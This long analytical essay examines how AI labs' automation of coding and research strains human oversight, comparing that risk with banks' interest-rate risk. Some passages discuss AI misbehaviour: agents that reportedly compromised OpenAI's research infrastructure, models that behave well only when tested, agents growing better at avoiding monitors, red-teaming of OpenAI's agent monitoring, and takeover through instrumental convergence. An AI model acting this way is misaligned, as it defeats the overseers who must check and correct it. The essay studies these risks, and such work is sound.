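The leading AI companies have handed far more of their coding to AI than these public projects appear to have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity and not quality, but quantity matters a great deal for the people who review the code.

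Eightfold growth over two years averages about 9 percent a month, so the 8 percent in the example is plausible. An engineer who spent four hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need 32 hours a week to read it all at the same speed. Someone who no longer writes code could just about manage that, but not the 64 hours that another doubling would require.

Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. This is partly reassuring, because reviewers who approved everything at a glance would not slow the work down. But it also gives the company a strong incentive to shorten reviews.

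By August, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, according to company figures that Bodkin and colleagues cite. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work. At OpenAI, agents were by then running for about three workdays for every human workday, and the researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he "barely" looked at raw code anymore.

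Google's figures also don't show how closely people check AI-written code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*, AI generates three-quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and engineers then review it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). But someone can steer a change by rejecting an agent's first attempt and then accept the second without reading it. The 88 percent figure is therefore better evidence of how often the AI still needs help than of how well staff understand the code.

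As models improve, people will presumably have less need to find out what AI-written code does. At Anthropic, the rate at which staff correct Claude or take over from it has been falling for a year, even on the hardest tasks. The company takes this as evidence that Claude's code works, which is probably the main reason for the decline. But the rate would also fall if people were checking less carefully.

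Faster progress would also raise the demand for oversight. According to Globaia's summary, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. METR considered both estimates quite uncertain. DeepMind said in its October report that it had seen no significant speed-up from AI, but a month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)).

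### How much people need to understand

Hiring more reviewers would help with the volume, but it may not be enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent makes people worse at supervising it. Supervisors practise the underlying work less and gradually lose track of what the system is doing. The agent keeps asking for permission, and most requests are fine, so they get used to agreeing. When the rare dangerous request arrives, they have to step in with less skill and less knowledge of the situation than someone who had been doing the work all along. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

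Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training may produce more such summaries, which would make careful checking even less likely.

This is a position paper, and some parts of its argument are better supported than others. The direct evidence that experts lose skills when they use AI is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. But supervisors can fail without losing any skill, because they have too much to approve and nearly all of it is fine. The claim about training is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possible loop, not one that anyone has measured.

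People do adapt to working with AI agents, but some of their adaptations are shortcuts that let mistakes through. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which some experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also argue that adapting to agents is different from learning when to trust search engines, because a search engine only offers pages to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that its user has to follow and authorise as they happen.

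Lin and colleagues take the argument further in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (2026). According to a summary by Bodkin and colleagues, they propose a critical level of understanding below which an overseer may still have the authority to approve or reject work but has no sound basis for choosing. Lin and colleagues recommend that organisations periodically check what people understand without AI help, and take corrective action when it is too little.

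A sceptic could point out that programmers already approve things they don't understand in detail. Most never read the machine code that runs on the chip. They write in a more convenient language, and a program called a compiler translates it. Chan and colleagues use this comparison to show how automation might improve oversight, because compilers let people build more complicated software that still behaves roughly as they intended.

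Comparing AI agents to compilers is useful, but compilers follow exact rules and rarely have bugs, while a request to an agent in ordinary English leaves many choices open. If an engineer asks an agent to "remove the broken records" from a dataset, the agent has to decide which records count as broken. Somebody needs to know what it decided, even if nobody reads every line of the program that removed them.

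The minimum understanding required must therefore be less than complete. Bodkin and colleagues would require at least one responsible person to be able to explain each important aspect of a piece of work, and they propose comprehension audits to check this. They don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which nobody in the field can fully do. This makes the requirement workable, but it doesn't tell us how little understanding would leave oversight in name only. There may be no sharp threshold, and the level surely depends on the task. A script that draws one chart needs far less scrutiny than the code that trains a model for millions of people.

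### AI systems that check other AI systems

AI that can write code can also help check it. This is the best hope of closing the gap, because automated checking can grow along with the output. In the queue example, a tool that cut the human time each change needs by about 7 percent a month, without loss of quality, would keep the reviewer at 70 percent utilisation indefinitely.

Anthropic has an automated reviewer read proposed code changes before they can be merged. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind previous incidents on claude.ai. This is a real improvement, because some very good engineers had missed those bugs. But because the analysis started from only those bugs, it doesn't show how many of the bugs that people catch would get past the automated reviewer. A company would need to know that before it let people stop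 reading the changes.

A similar tool would also help the hypothetical reviewer. If it caught a third of the seven flaws the reviewer misses each month, about five would still get through, compared with one at the start.

AI may also speed up research on oversight. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company scored each solution by how much it narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, so the result is encouraging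 more for the pace of research than as a working safeguard.

Automated checkers have weaknesses of their own. A reviewer built on the same model as the programmer may misread an ambiguous instruction the same way, and then both will agree that the code is right. Bodkin and colleagues note that a monitoring system is also software that someone has to understand. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its own AI agents.

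Automated checks will probably catch many mistakes that people would miss, so these problems are not a reason to avoid them. But the checks make human oversight harder to judge. Reviewers who spend 24 minutes on a change because a good tool has done the rest look the same in the records as reviewers who spend 24 minutes because they have stopped caring. The first team may have no oversight gap. To tell the two apart, a company has to find out which mistakes get past both the people and the tool.

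### What could turn the gap into a failure

One possible trigger is the discovery of a flaw that has already spread. Suppose an AI company keeps its test questions out of its training data, because a model that has seen the answers will score too well. An agent rewrites the filter that removes the questions and accidentally lets some through. The reviewer skims the change, which passes its automated tests. Over the next year the company trains several models on data that contains those questions, and their scores on safety tests look excellent. Other teams rely on those scores when deciding what the models may do unsupervised.

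An attentive reviewer could have fixed the filter in ten minutes on the day of the change. A year later, the company has to work out which models are affected, which test results it can still trust and which decisions depended on them. Something as small as a customer asking why the model does so much worse on new questions might trigger this investigation. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in a trained model are expensive to fix, because the company has to retrain it, and that some may be impossible to detect.

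An emergency that nobody understands well enough to fix could also expose the gap. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

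Claude made that emergency much less serious. But the next one might come during an outage, or the AI might be under suspicion, as OpenAI's agents were in July after they had compromised the company's research infrastructure. Engineers cannot safely rely on a system to diagnose a fault it may have caused. In either case, they would have to rely on their own knowledge of the code, and the estimate of two or three days holds only if they still have it. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

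## Where the comparison between interest-rate risk and AI risk holds and where it fails

A software team that cannot repair code it approved is like a bank that cannot repay depositors it had counted on to stay. The table matches the parts of the bank's problem with those of the two AI risks.

| | Interest-rate risk | Dependence on AI | Weakening oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Losses on long-term assets, with depositors who could leave | Essential work that staff can no longer do without the AI | Undetected flaws, and work that nobody understands |
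| Unit of measurement | Dollars of economic value lost per point that rates rise | None agreed. One candidate is the share of work staff could do without the AI | None agreed. One candidate is the hours of careful review needed minus the hours done |
| Buffer | Equity | Fallback capacity | Oversight capacity |
| Key assumption | Depositors will stay | Staff can take over | Whoever approved the work understood it |
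| What hides the build-up | Held-to-maturity accounting and steady income | Rising productivity and short outages | Complete review records and quick approvals |
| Trigger | News that makes large depositors leave | A long outage, a shared flaw or the loss of a supplier | An old flaw coming to light, or an emergency that staff must fix themselves |
| Backstop | Deposit insurance and central bank lending | No public one. Some customers can switch supplier | No public one. Some companies can restore an earlier version |
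| Supervisor | Bank examiners | Mostly the organisation's own managers | Mostly the company's own staff, sometimes with outside evaluators |

### Assumptions that fail in a crisis

The three columns are most alike in the key assumption row. In each, a headline measure looks healthy because of an assumption that is usually true but turns out to be false in the crisis.

Drechsler and colleagues describe a bank's cheap deposits as an intangible asset, which lasts only as long as customers stay. Investors seem to have counted on this asset, since bank shares held up until Silicon Valley Bank failed, then dropped 20 percent and stayed down. The deposits looked much less dependable that week, although the banks' bonds had not suddenly become worse.

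An insurer that says its staff could process claims by hand is also counting on capacity it may not have. In the claims office described earlier, managers might assume that the 20 remaining employees could each still process 20 claims a day without the AI, for a total of 400, when the real total is 160. Similarly, people who build on a piece of code tend to assume that somebody understands it because it was approved. They may learn that nobody does only when it breaks.

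Uneventful months make these assumptions look safer than they are. A sensible manager will grow more confident with each one, although none of them resembled a crisis.

A change that increases the exposure can even improve the headline measure. Banks' income rose when interest rates rose, and the claims office's productivity rose when staff left. Watching the headline measure more closely therefore does not solve the problem.

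But the assumptions fail for different reasons. Depositors may leave because they expect others to, whereas a claims handler's skill doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. Drechsler and colleagues note that banks rely on loyal customers, as ordinary companies do, but only banks face runs, because depositors can demand their money back at any time. A company that depends on AI is more like an ordinary company than a bank. The nearest thing to a run would be thousands of customers leaving a troubled AI supplier at once and finding that the backup supplier can serve only the first to arrive.

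This difference weakens the comparison, but it also makes AI dependence easier to supervise. An insurer can test its dependence by switching off its AI for a day and counting the claims it still processes, whereas a bank cannot rehearse a run, because asking depositors to withdraw their money would probably start a real one.

### Units, prices and past failures

A bank and its examiner can both state the bank's interest-rate risk in dollars, even if they disagree about how much is too much. The AI risks have no such unit. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity, the use of agents and how often people step in, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these figures measures how well staff understand the work. Chan and colleagues add that it is unclear how often human reviewers miss mistakes introduced by AI.

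An agreed unit for interest-rate risk does not guarantee that banks will control the risk or that economists will agree on its size. Silicon Valley Bank measured its exposure in the standard way, yet breached its own limits on and off for years. Economists using public data have put the share of US banks at risk of a run at anything from under 1 percent to a third, but they could work out why they disagreed. Two people arguing about whether an insurer depends too much on AI may be thinking of different quantities. The lack of a unit makes AI risk harder to assess, but it does not weaken the comparison, because a risk can build up in the same way whether or not anyone can measure it.

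AI exposures are also harder to measure because they have no market prices. Jiang and colleagues could estimate losses at every US bank from the prices of traded securities, but no market puts a price on an engineer's understanding of a codebase. Still, AI exposures resemble Silicon Valley Bank's deposits more than its bonds. No market put a separate price on the depositors' loyalty, which mattered at least as much as the value of the bonds.

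Banking also has a long record of failures to learn from. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) assembles data on most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, over 5,000 of the roughly 37,000 banks in the data failed. Failing banks typically had rising losses, weakening solvency and a growing reliance on expensive funding from outside their core deposits. These signs made failures highly predictable from published accounts. Runs were common before deposit insurance, but the banks that failed in them were usually already weak.

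This research makes it harder to treat Silicon Valley Bank as a typical bank failure. The bank had large losses, consistent with the research, but most of them were not reflected in its reported equity, and it paid little interest on its deposits. If most failing banks show clear signs of trouble in their accounts, organisations that depend too much on AI may also be easier to spot than the comparison suggests.

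Correia and colleagues could compare thousands of failed banks with thousands of survivors. No similar record exists of organisations that failed because they had come to depend on AI or had stopped overseeing it properly, so nobody can yet check which warning signs precede such failures. Supervisors have to choose the signs by reasoning about how a failure would happen, which is a serious handicap and will probably remain one until there are some failures to study.

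### Backstops

The Richmond Fed notes that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were designed largely to prevent bank runs. Deposit insurance works mainly by changing what people expect, so the insurer often has nothing to pay. Central bank loans supply the cash a bank needs in a run.

Nobody can lend an insurer 30 trained claims handlers overnight, or give an AI company an engineer who already understands its code. A public reserve of computing power might keep a bankrupt supplier's models running, but it would be useless if the models were faulty. A promise of help would not be enough, because the insurer's claims would still need to be processed.

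The lack of a backstop makes the AI case harder. It may also help slightly, because a company with no hope of rescue has more reason to maintain its own fallback, provided it has noticed that it needs one.

### When AI helps with oversight, and when it misleads

The best reason to doubt the comparison is that AI can also reduce the risk it adds to. It can help people check AI-written code, whereas a bond cannot help an examiner value it. Rising interest rates also bring a bank some relief through its deposits, but that relief disappears if depositors leave, while bugs fixed with the help of an automated checker stay fixed. A company that uses AI to find and repair old mistakes may be getting safer, so a supervisor should not assume that exposure grows whenever the use of AI does.

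One reason AI could speed up risky work more than safety work, according to Chan and colleagues, is that safety is harder to measure than capability. This is partly because AI systems may try to hide misbehaviour. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would be like Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road.

Bonds behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Silicon Valley Bank's managers changed the assumptions in their model, but outsiders could still estimate the losses from market prices. A deceptive AI system is closer to fraud than to interest-rate risk, because in fraud someone deliberately makes the figures look healthy. This makes the AI risk much harder to detect, since passing more tests of the same kind might only add to false confidence.

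*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, from active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines their control. Interest-rate risk is a reasonable model for the passive kind but a poor one for the active kind.

### Gradual disempowerment

Silicon Valley Bank became fragile over several years, then failed in two days. AI might instead cause a slow loss that never ends in a sudden failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies this way.

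They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of it. If AI did most of the work, businesses would need fewer workers, and people would have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

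In the milder version of this future, people remain comfortable as the economy grows quickly, crime falls and public services improve, but they have less and less influence over any of it. Economic growth is the healthy headline measure that hides this loss of influence. But nothing in this future corresponds to a bank run. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends with a triggering event, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require one. A supervisor who waits for a crisis before acting might therefore wait until people no longer have the power to respond.

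Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice the problem and still struggle to stop it, because a remedy in one part of society can weaken another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages to AI, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such accounts underestimate people. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back. He expects organised opposition and conflict, which could reverse the trend or change its direction abruptly. He also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social break, much as the belief that a bank will fail can make it fail.

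Jedlička's historical examples are illustrations, so they cannot show that opposition would succeed. But his criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why resistance might fail, but even failed resistance could involve a lot of visible conflict.

It is also hard to tell when disempowerment has happened. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point for how well they serve people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines disempowerment, and warns that people may cede authority before anyone detects the loss of control.

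People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects different values than the work of people without AI. The economy could then drift away from what people want, even with a person in every job.

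### Slow adoption and sudden failure

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

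AI adoption may well be slow, but it can still end in sudden failure. An organisation may take years to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and connect its other software to an AI system, and over those years it loses the ability to work without one. Slow adoption does give supervisors more time to notice the problem. It also makes organisations less likely to all become fragile at once, unless many of them rely on the same supplier.

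In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that today's AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects against a sudden takeover for now. But he expects that making AI reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around it, which worries him more than a rebellion does. He contrasts these agents with Waymo's driverless taxis, which started in a marked-off part of suburban Phoenix with new roads and sunny weather. By June 2026 the taxis had driven over 270 million miles, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

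An insurer could likewise make its AI more reliable by simplifying its forms and procedures to suit the system. These changes might reduce everyday mistakes but also make the office harder to run by hand, so failures could become rarer and more serious.

### A single capable system

Others think the main danger is one extremely capable AI system. Kasirzadeh associates this decisive hypothesis with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. One argument for it is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones. An AI system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, which is why the paperclip machine would seize power.

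The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of *recursive self-improvement*, in which it helps build better AI, which then does the same. The group expects this to produce models so capable that the usual limits on what AI can do no longer matter.

If that is right, the comparison with banks is much less useful. A powerful enough AI system would bring down even an institution with no underlying weakness, and an insurer that practised manual work every week would be no safer from it. Oversight would still matter inside the company that built the system, since people there would have the best chance of noticing a problem early.

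An AI catastrophe could also build slowly and then happen suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed in 2019 that AI could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as societies pursued whatever they could measure. He thought AI systems that tended to expand their own influence could also come to dominate and cause "sudden breakdowns".

### What would favour each view

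People on two sides of this dispute have looked for predictions that would separate them. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and several forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. But they agreed that the normal-technology view would have failed if, within a decade, companies developed and deployed AI that can do almost everything top humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong.

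The evidence on AI self-improvement is mixed. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress supports the AI Futures Project's view, but Kapoor and colleagues report that when frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected their papers. They think the gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked answers is growing. The case that humans remain a bottleneck would be much weaker if agents' papers began to pass such reviews and progress kept accelerating as fewer people took part. AI companies would probably see signs of this first. Both sides in the joint essay think rapid acceleration in secret would be dangerous, and they want the public to learn quickly about capabilities and safety incidents.

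Under gradual disempowerment, labour's share of the economy would fall far below 60 percent while output grew, and attempts to return decisions to people would keep failing. The fall in labour's share would not be enough to show disempowerment by itself, because people might live on investments or public payments and still have a real say in decisions. If governments or companies took important decisions back from AI and kept them, that would be evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' view and for Jedlička's.

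If the comparison with banks holds, the damage from losing an AI system should depend more on how heavily the organisation relied on it than on what caused the loss. Suppose two insurers lose the same system for a month, and only one has kept its manual skills. If that insurer recovers within days while the other is still clearing its backlog six months later, the result would support the comparison. If both recover within a week, dependence on AI is probably less dangerous than the comparison suggests.

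## Which indicators could reveal the build-up early

A supervisor needs to know which insurers are fragile before they lose their AI, so a useful indicator has to change early enough for somebody to respond. It also has to measure exposure, such as the share of a company's work that staff could do without AI agents, as well as activity, such as the number of hours the agents run.

An indicator should be hard to improve without reducing the risk. Silicon Valley Bank made its interest-rate risk look smaller by changing an assumption in its model, and an insurer that uses AI to process claims could do the same by assuming that its staff still remember how to process them. The indicator also needs a level at which a particular person must act, because otherwise people can watch it get worse for years.

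### Fourteen metrics for automated AI research

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their own research and how this affects progress and oversight. The table groups the metrics by what they mainly track. The timing column shows whether each metric would probably change before a failure of oversight, such as the discovery of an old flaw.

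| Mainly tracks | Metric | Timing | Published by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI could do | AI's scores on research tasks | Leading | Yes, often with new models |
| | AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams | Leading | Occasional studies |
| How much AI does | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Leading | Some surveys at Anthropic |
| | Computing power used for each activity | Leading | Snapshots from Anthropic and OpenAI |
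| | Computing as a share of research spending | Leading, but weak | No regular figures |
| Speed of progress | Computing power needed to reach a given score | Leading, but weak | No regular figures |
| Ability to oversee | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Leading | An outside test at OpenAI |
| | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Leading, but slow | No regular figures |
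| Oversight achieved | Time researchers spend on each activity | Leading | No regular figures |
| | Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Mostly lagging | One look back at past bugs at Anthropic |
| Oversight needed | Tests for behaviour that developers did not intend | Leading | Yes, often with new models |
| | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Leading | No regular figures |
| | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Lagging for small incidents, leading for larger ones | Individual incidents |
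| | Lists of what AI may do without approval | Leading | No regular figures |

Chan and colleagues call many of their metrics lagging because they measure automation that has already happened. Only the tests of what AI can do are meant to give a signal before automation happens. But a metric that lags behind automation can still give a signal before a failure. For example, reviewers may have too little time for each change many months before anyone finds a flaw they missed.

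Four of the metrics are especially relevant to whether oversight is weakening.

Software could record how much *time researchers spend on oversight*, perhaps by having an AI system classify what is on their screens. A company would then report the typical share of time spent reviewing AI's output rather than writing code or designing experiments. Staff may reasonably object to being watched this closely, and the software would miss any thinking they do away from the screen. Total hours can also hide a fall in the time spent on each review. The overloaded reviewer in the earlier example spent 112 hours a month on reviews both at the start and a year later, but the time per change fell from 60 minutes to 24. The company would see this only if it divided the hours by the number of changes.

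Counting *defects by level of review* is the most direct way to check whether oversight works. For a random sample of AI-generated work, the company records who reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects people found, how serious they were and when they were found. If quick reviews let through as many defects as careful ones, the quick ones may be enough. The comparison has to account for people usually reviewing riskier work more carefully.

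Serious flaws are rare, however, so detecting an increase requires re-examining many approved changes. In the same example, about 1 percent of approved changes contained a serious flaw at the start and about 2.6 percent a year later. A second, hour-long review would catch 80 percent of them. If the company re-examined 50 approved changes, it would expect to find 0.4 flaws at the start and one a year later, but that difference could easily be due to chance. With 500 changes it would expect to find four and about ten, but the checking would take one person more than three months. Minor defects are more common and therefore easier to count, but a reviewer who is good at catching them may still miss serious flaws.

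To track *AI use in high-stakes decisions*, a company would survey the people involved in each decision to launch a large training run, move computing power between teams or release a model. Respondents would say whether AI supplied the options, whether they adopted its recommendation largely unchanged, and what oversight they exercised. The questions could go on the form they already sign. Chan and colleagues would worry most if AI's role in these decisions grew while defects in its work also increased. They warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

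*Permission lists* set out which actions AI systems may take and what approval each requires, for example to change software already in use, start a training run or open sensitive data. Companies have to make these decisions anyway, so compiling a list takes fairly little work. It is also one of the earliest signals available, since a company usually permits an action before its agents take it thousands of times. But the list covers only formal rules. A company might require human approval for every training run but have a manager who approves each one within ten seconds. An auditor would also need to see how often people refuse requests and how many exceptions the company grants.

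### What the companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI released detailed figures on automation in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people and software oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). An annual report published in February would have missed almost all of this rise.

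The oversight figures are harder to interpret. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that a monitoring system blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or roughly 20,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people see only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. That may be sensible if the automated ranking is good. But the figures measure how much the monitors block and flag, not how many dangerous actions they miss. If the share of blocked actions halved next year, the agents might have become safer or better at avoiding the monitor.

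AI also does some of the measuring. Anthropic had Claude investigate how its staff carry out a large sample of research tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each one was. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and leaves out uncertain cases. There is probably no other practical way to grade thousands of tasks. Still, people should regularly grade a sample by hand, because an error shared by the agent and its grader would not show up in the results. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its metrics from inside the company.

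Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has proposed a level at which any of these figures would trigger limits.

### Signs of automation and signs of attention

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop in July 2025 for researchers, forecasters and policy experts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sorts the workshop's indicators into three groups.

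The first group consists of broad abilities that AI would probably need before it could automate most research: completing tasks that take people months, coping with vague instructions and changing circumstances, and learning new skills as it works. These could be leading indicators, but good measures existed only for the length of tasks AI could complete.

The second group of indicators tests skills specific to AI research, which rise in level from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for the top two levels. They warn that evidence of progress there might not appear until shortly before full automation, so they suggest watching how quickly AI advances through the lower levels.

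The third group contains signs from inside companies, such as spending, hiring, the size of tasks staff delegate to AI, and the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. These reflect real use but usually change later. Hiring may be especially slow to change, because a company could sideline its researchers well before it stopped employing them. Toner and colleagues rated three indicators as especially valuable and feasible to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of technical progress, and researchers' own impressions.

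Most of these track automation rather than oversight, and a company could be highly automated and well supervised. The five proxies that Bodkin and colleagues propose are closer to the exposure, because they concern how much attention people pay:

- *Specification* is how concretely people state what they want from an agent.
- *Interaction depth* is how far they question, investigate and redirect its work.
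- *Inspection* is how often and for how long they look at what it produces.
- *Documentation* covers whether written explanations are complete and accurate, and how much people revise them.
- *Review* covers how often people review code, how quickly, and how much they comment.

The first four proxies depend largely on records of conversations between staff and their agents, which outsiders rarely see. Bodkin and colleagues measured only the last, in their study of public code, and no one has tested most of the others. Bodkin and colleagues intend the proxies as leading indicators to help an auditor decide where to look. Neither a bad value nor a stable one proves whether people still understand their work. The proxies would also be easy to game if managers set targets for them, since anyone can leave a file open for an hour or ask an agent a few pointless questions.

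### Four indicators of dependence

Organisations that merely use AI need a different and much shorter list of indicators. The one below is an illustration, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. All its values are invented and describe the insurer from the earlier example, which now uses AI in 12 critical tasks, including claims.

| Indicator | A year ago | Now | Level for action |
|---|---|---|---|
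| Working days until staff could process 400 urgent claims a day without AI | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Share of critical tasks with a fallback rehearsed in the past year | 50% | 25% | Below 75% |
| Supplier concentration, from near 0 (many suppliers) to 1 (one supplier) | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Share of test claims that staff decide correctly without AI | 94% | 82% | Below 90% |

Over the same year, the claims office's productivity rose by a quarter.

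The *time to restore a task without AI* is the indicator closest to the definition of deployment dependence. A year ago the office could process 400 claims a day by hand. The insurer estimates that the 20 remaining employees would need six weeks to get back to their old speed and do so again. Because this estimate could be far too optimistic, the second indicator counts only *rehearsed* fallbacks. The insurer has written plans for nine of its 12 tasks but has tested only three of them in the past year.

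*Supplier concentration* is the sum of the squared shares of critical tasks that rely on each supplier. Economists call this the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. With eight tasks on one supplier, three on another and one on a third, the insurer's score is

(8/12)² + (3/12)² + (1/12)² = 0.51

Suppose the insurer then learns that its two largest suppliers run their models in the same data centre. Counted by data centre, 11 tasks depend on one site and one task depends on another, so the score is 0.85. The first score was correct for suppliers but missed this shared dependence, which the insurer could not have discovered from its own contracts.

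*Unaided skill* is a separate indicator from speed because an employee who works through claims quickly but gets a fifth of them wrong is a poor fallback. The insurer should choose at random who takes the test, since managers will be tempted to send the few people who still remember the old system. Managers could also make the second indicator look better by calling fewer tasks critical, so someone outside their departments should own the list of critical tasks.

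All four indicators would change before a long outage, and tracking them would take a few days of staff time each year. The levels that should trigger action are harder to justify. Ten days might be reasonable for household insurance and disastrous for a hospital, and nobody has enough experience of long AI outages to say where the danger begins.

### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 argued that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Test scores would once have been the main evidence, but the model had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that they could no longer show how close it was to the danger level. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

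METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found significant problems with this survey. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 percent would therefore have given the same result as 16 who put it at one in a thousand, even though a 45 percent chance of reaching a danger level is not a low risk.

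Five of the 16 at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR saw no sign that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had only summaries of them. But following up only with people whose answers imply more risk can only move the result towards lower risk.

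The wording may have biased it in the same direction. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR, which has run its own trials of programmers' productivity, also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work. Even a perfectly accurate answer would have left a gap in the argument, because progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research.

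METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. The survey measured the risk wrongly, although its conclusion happened to be right this time.

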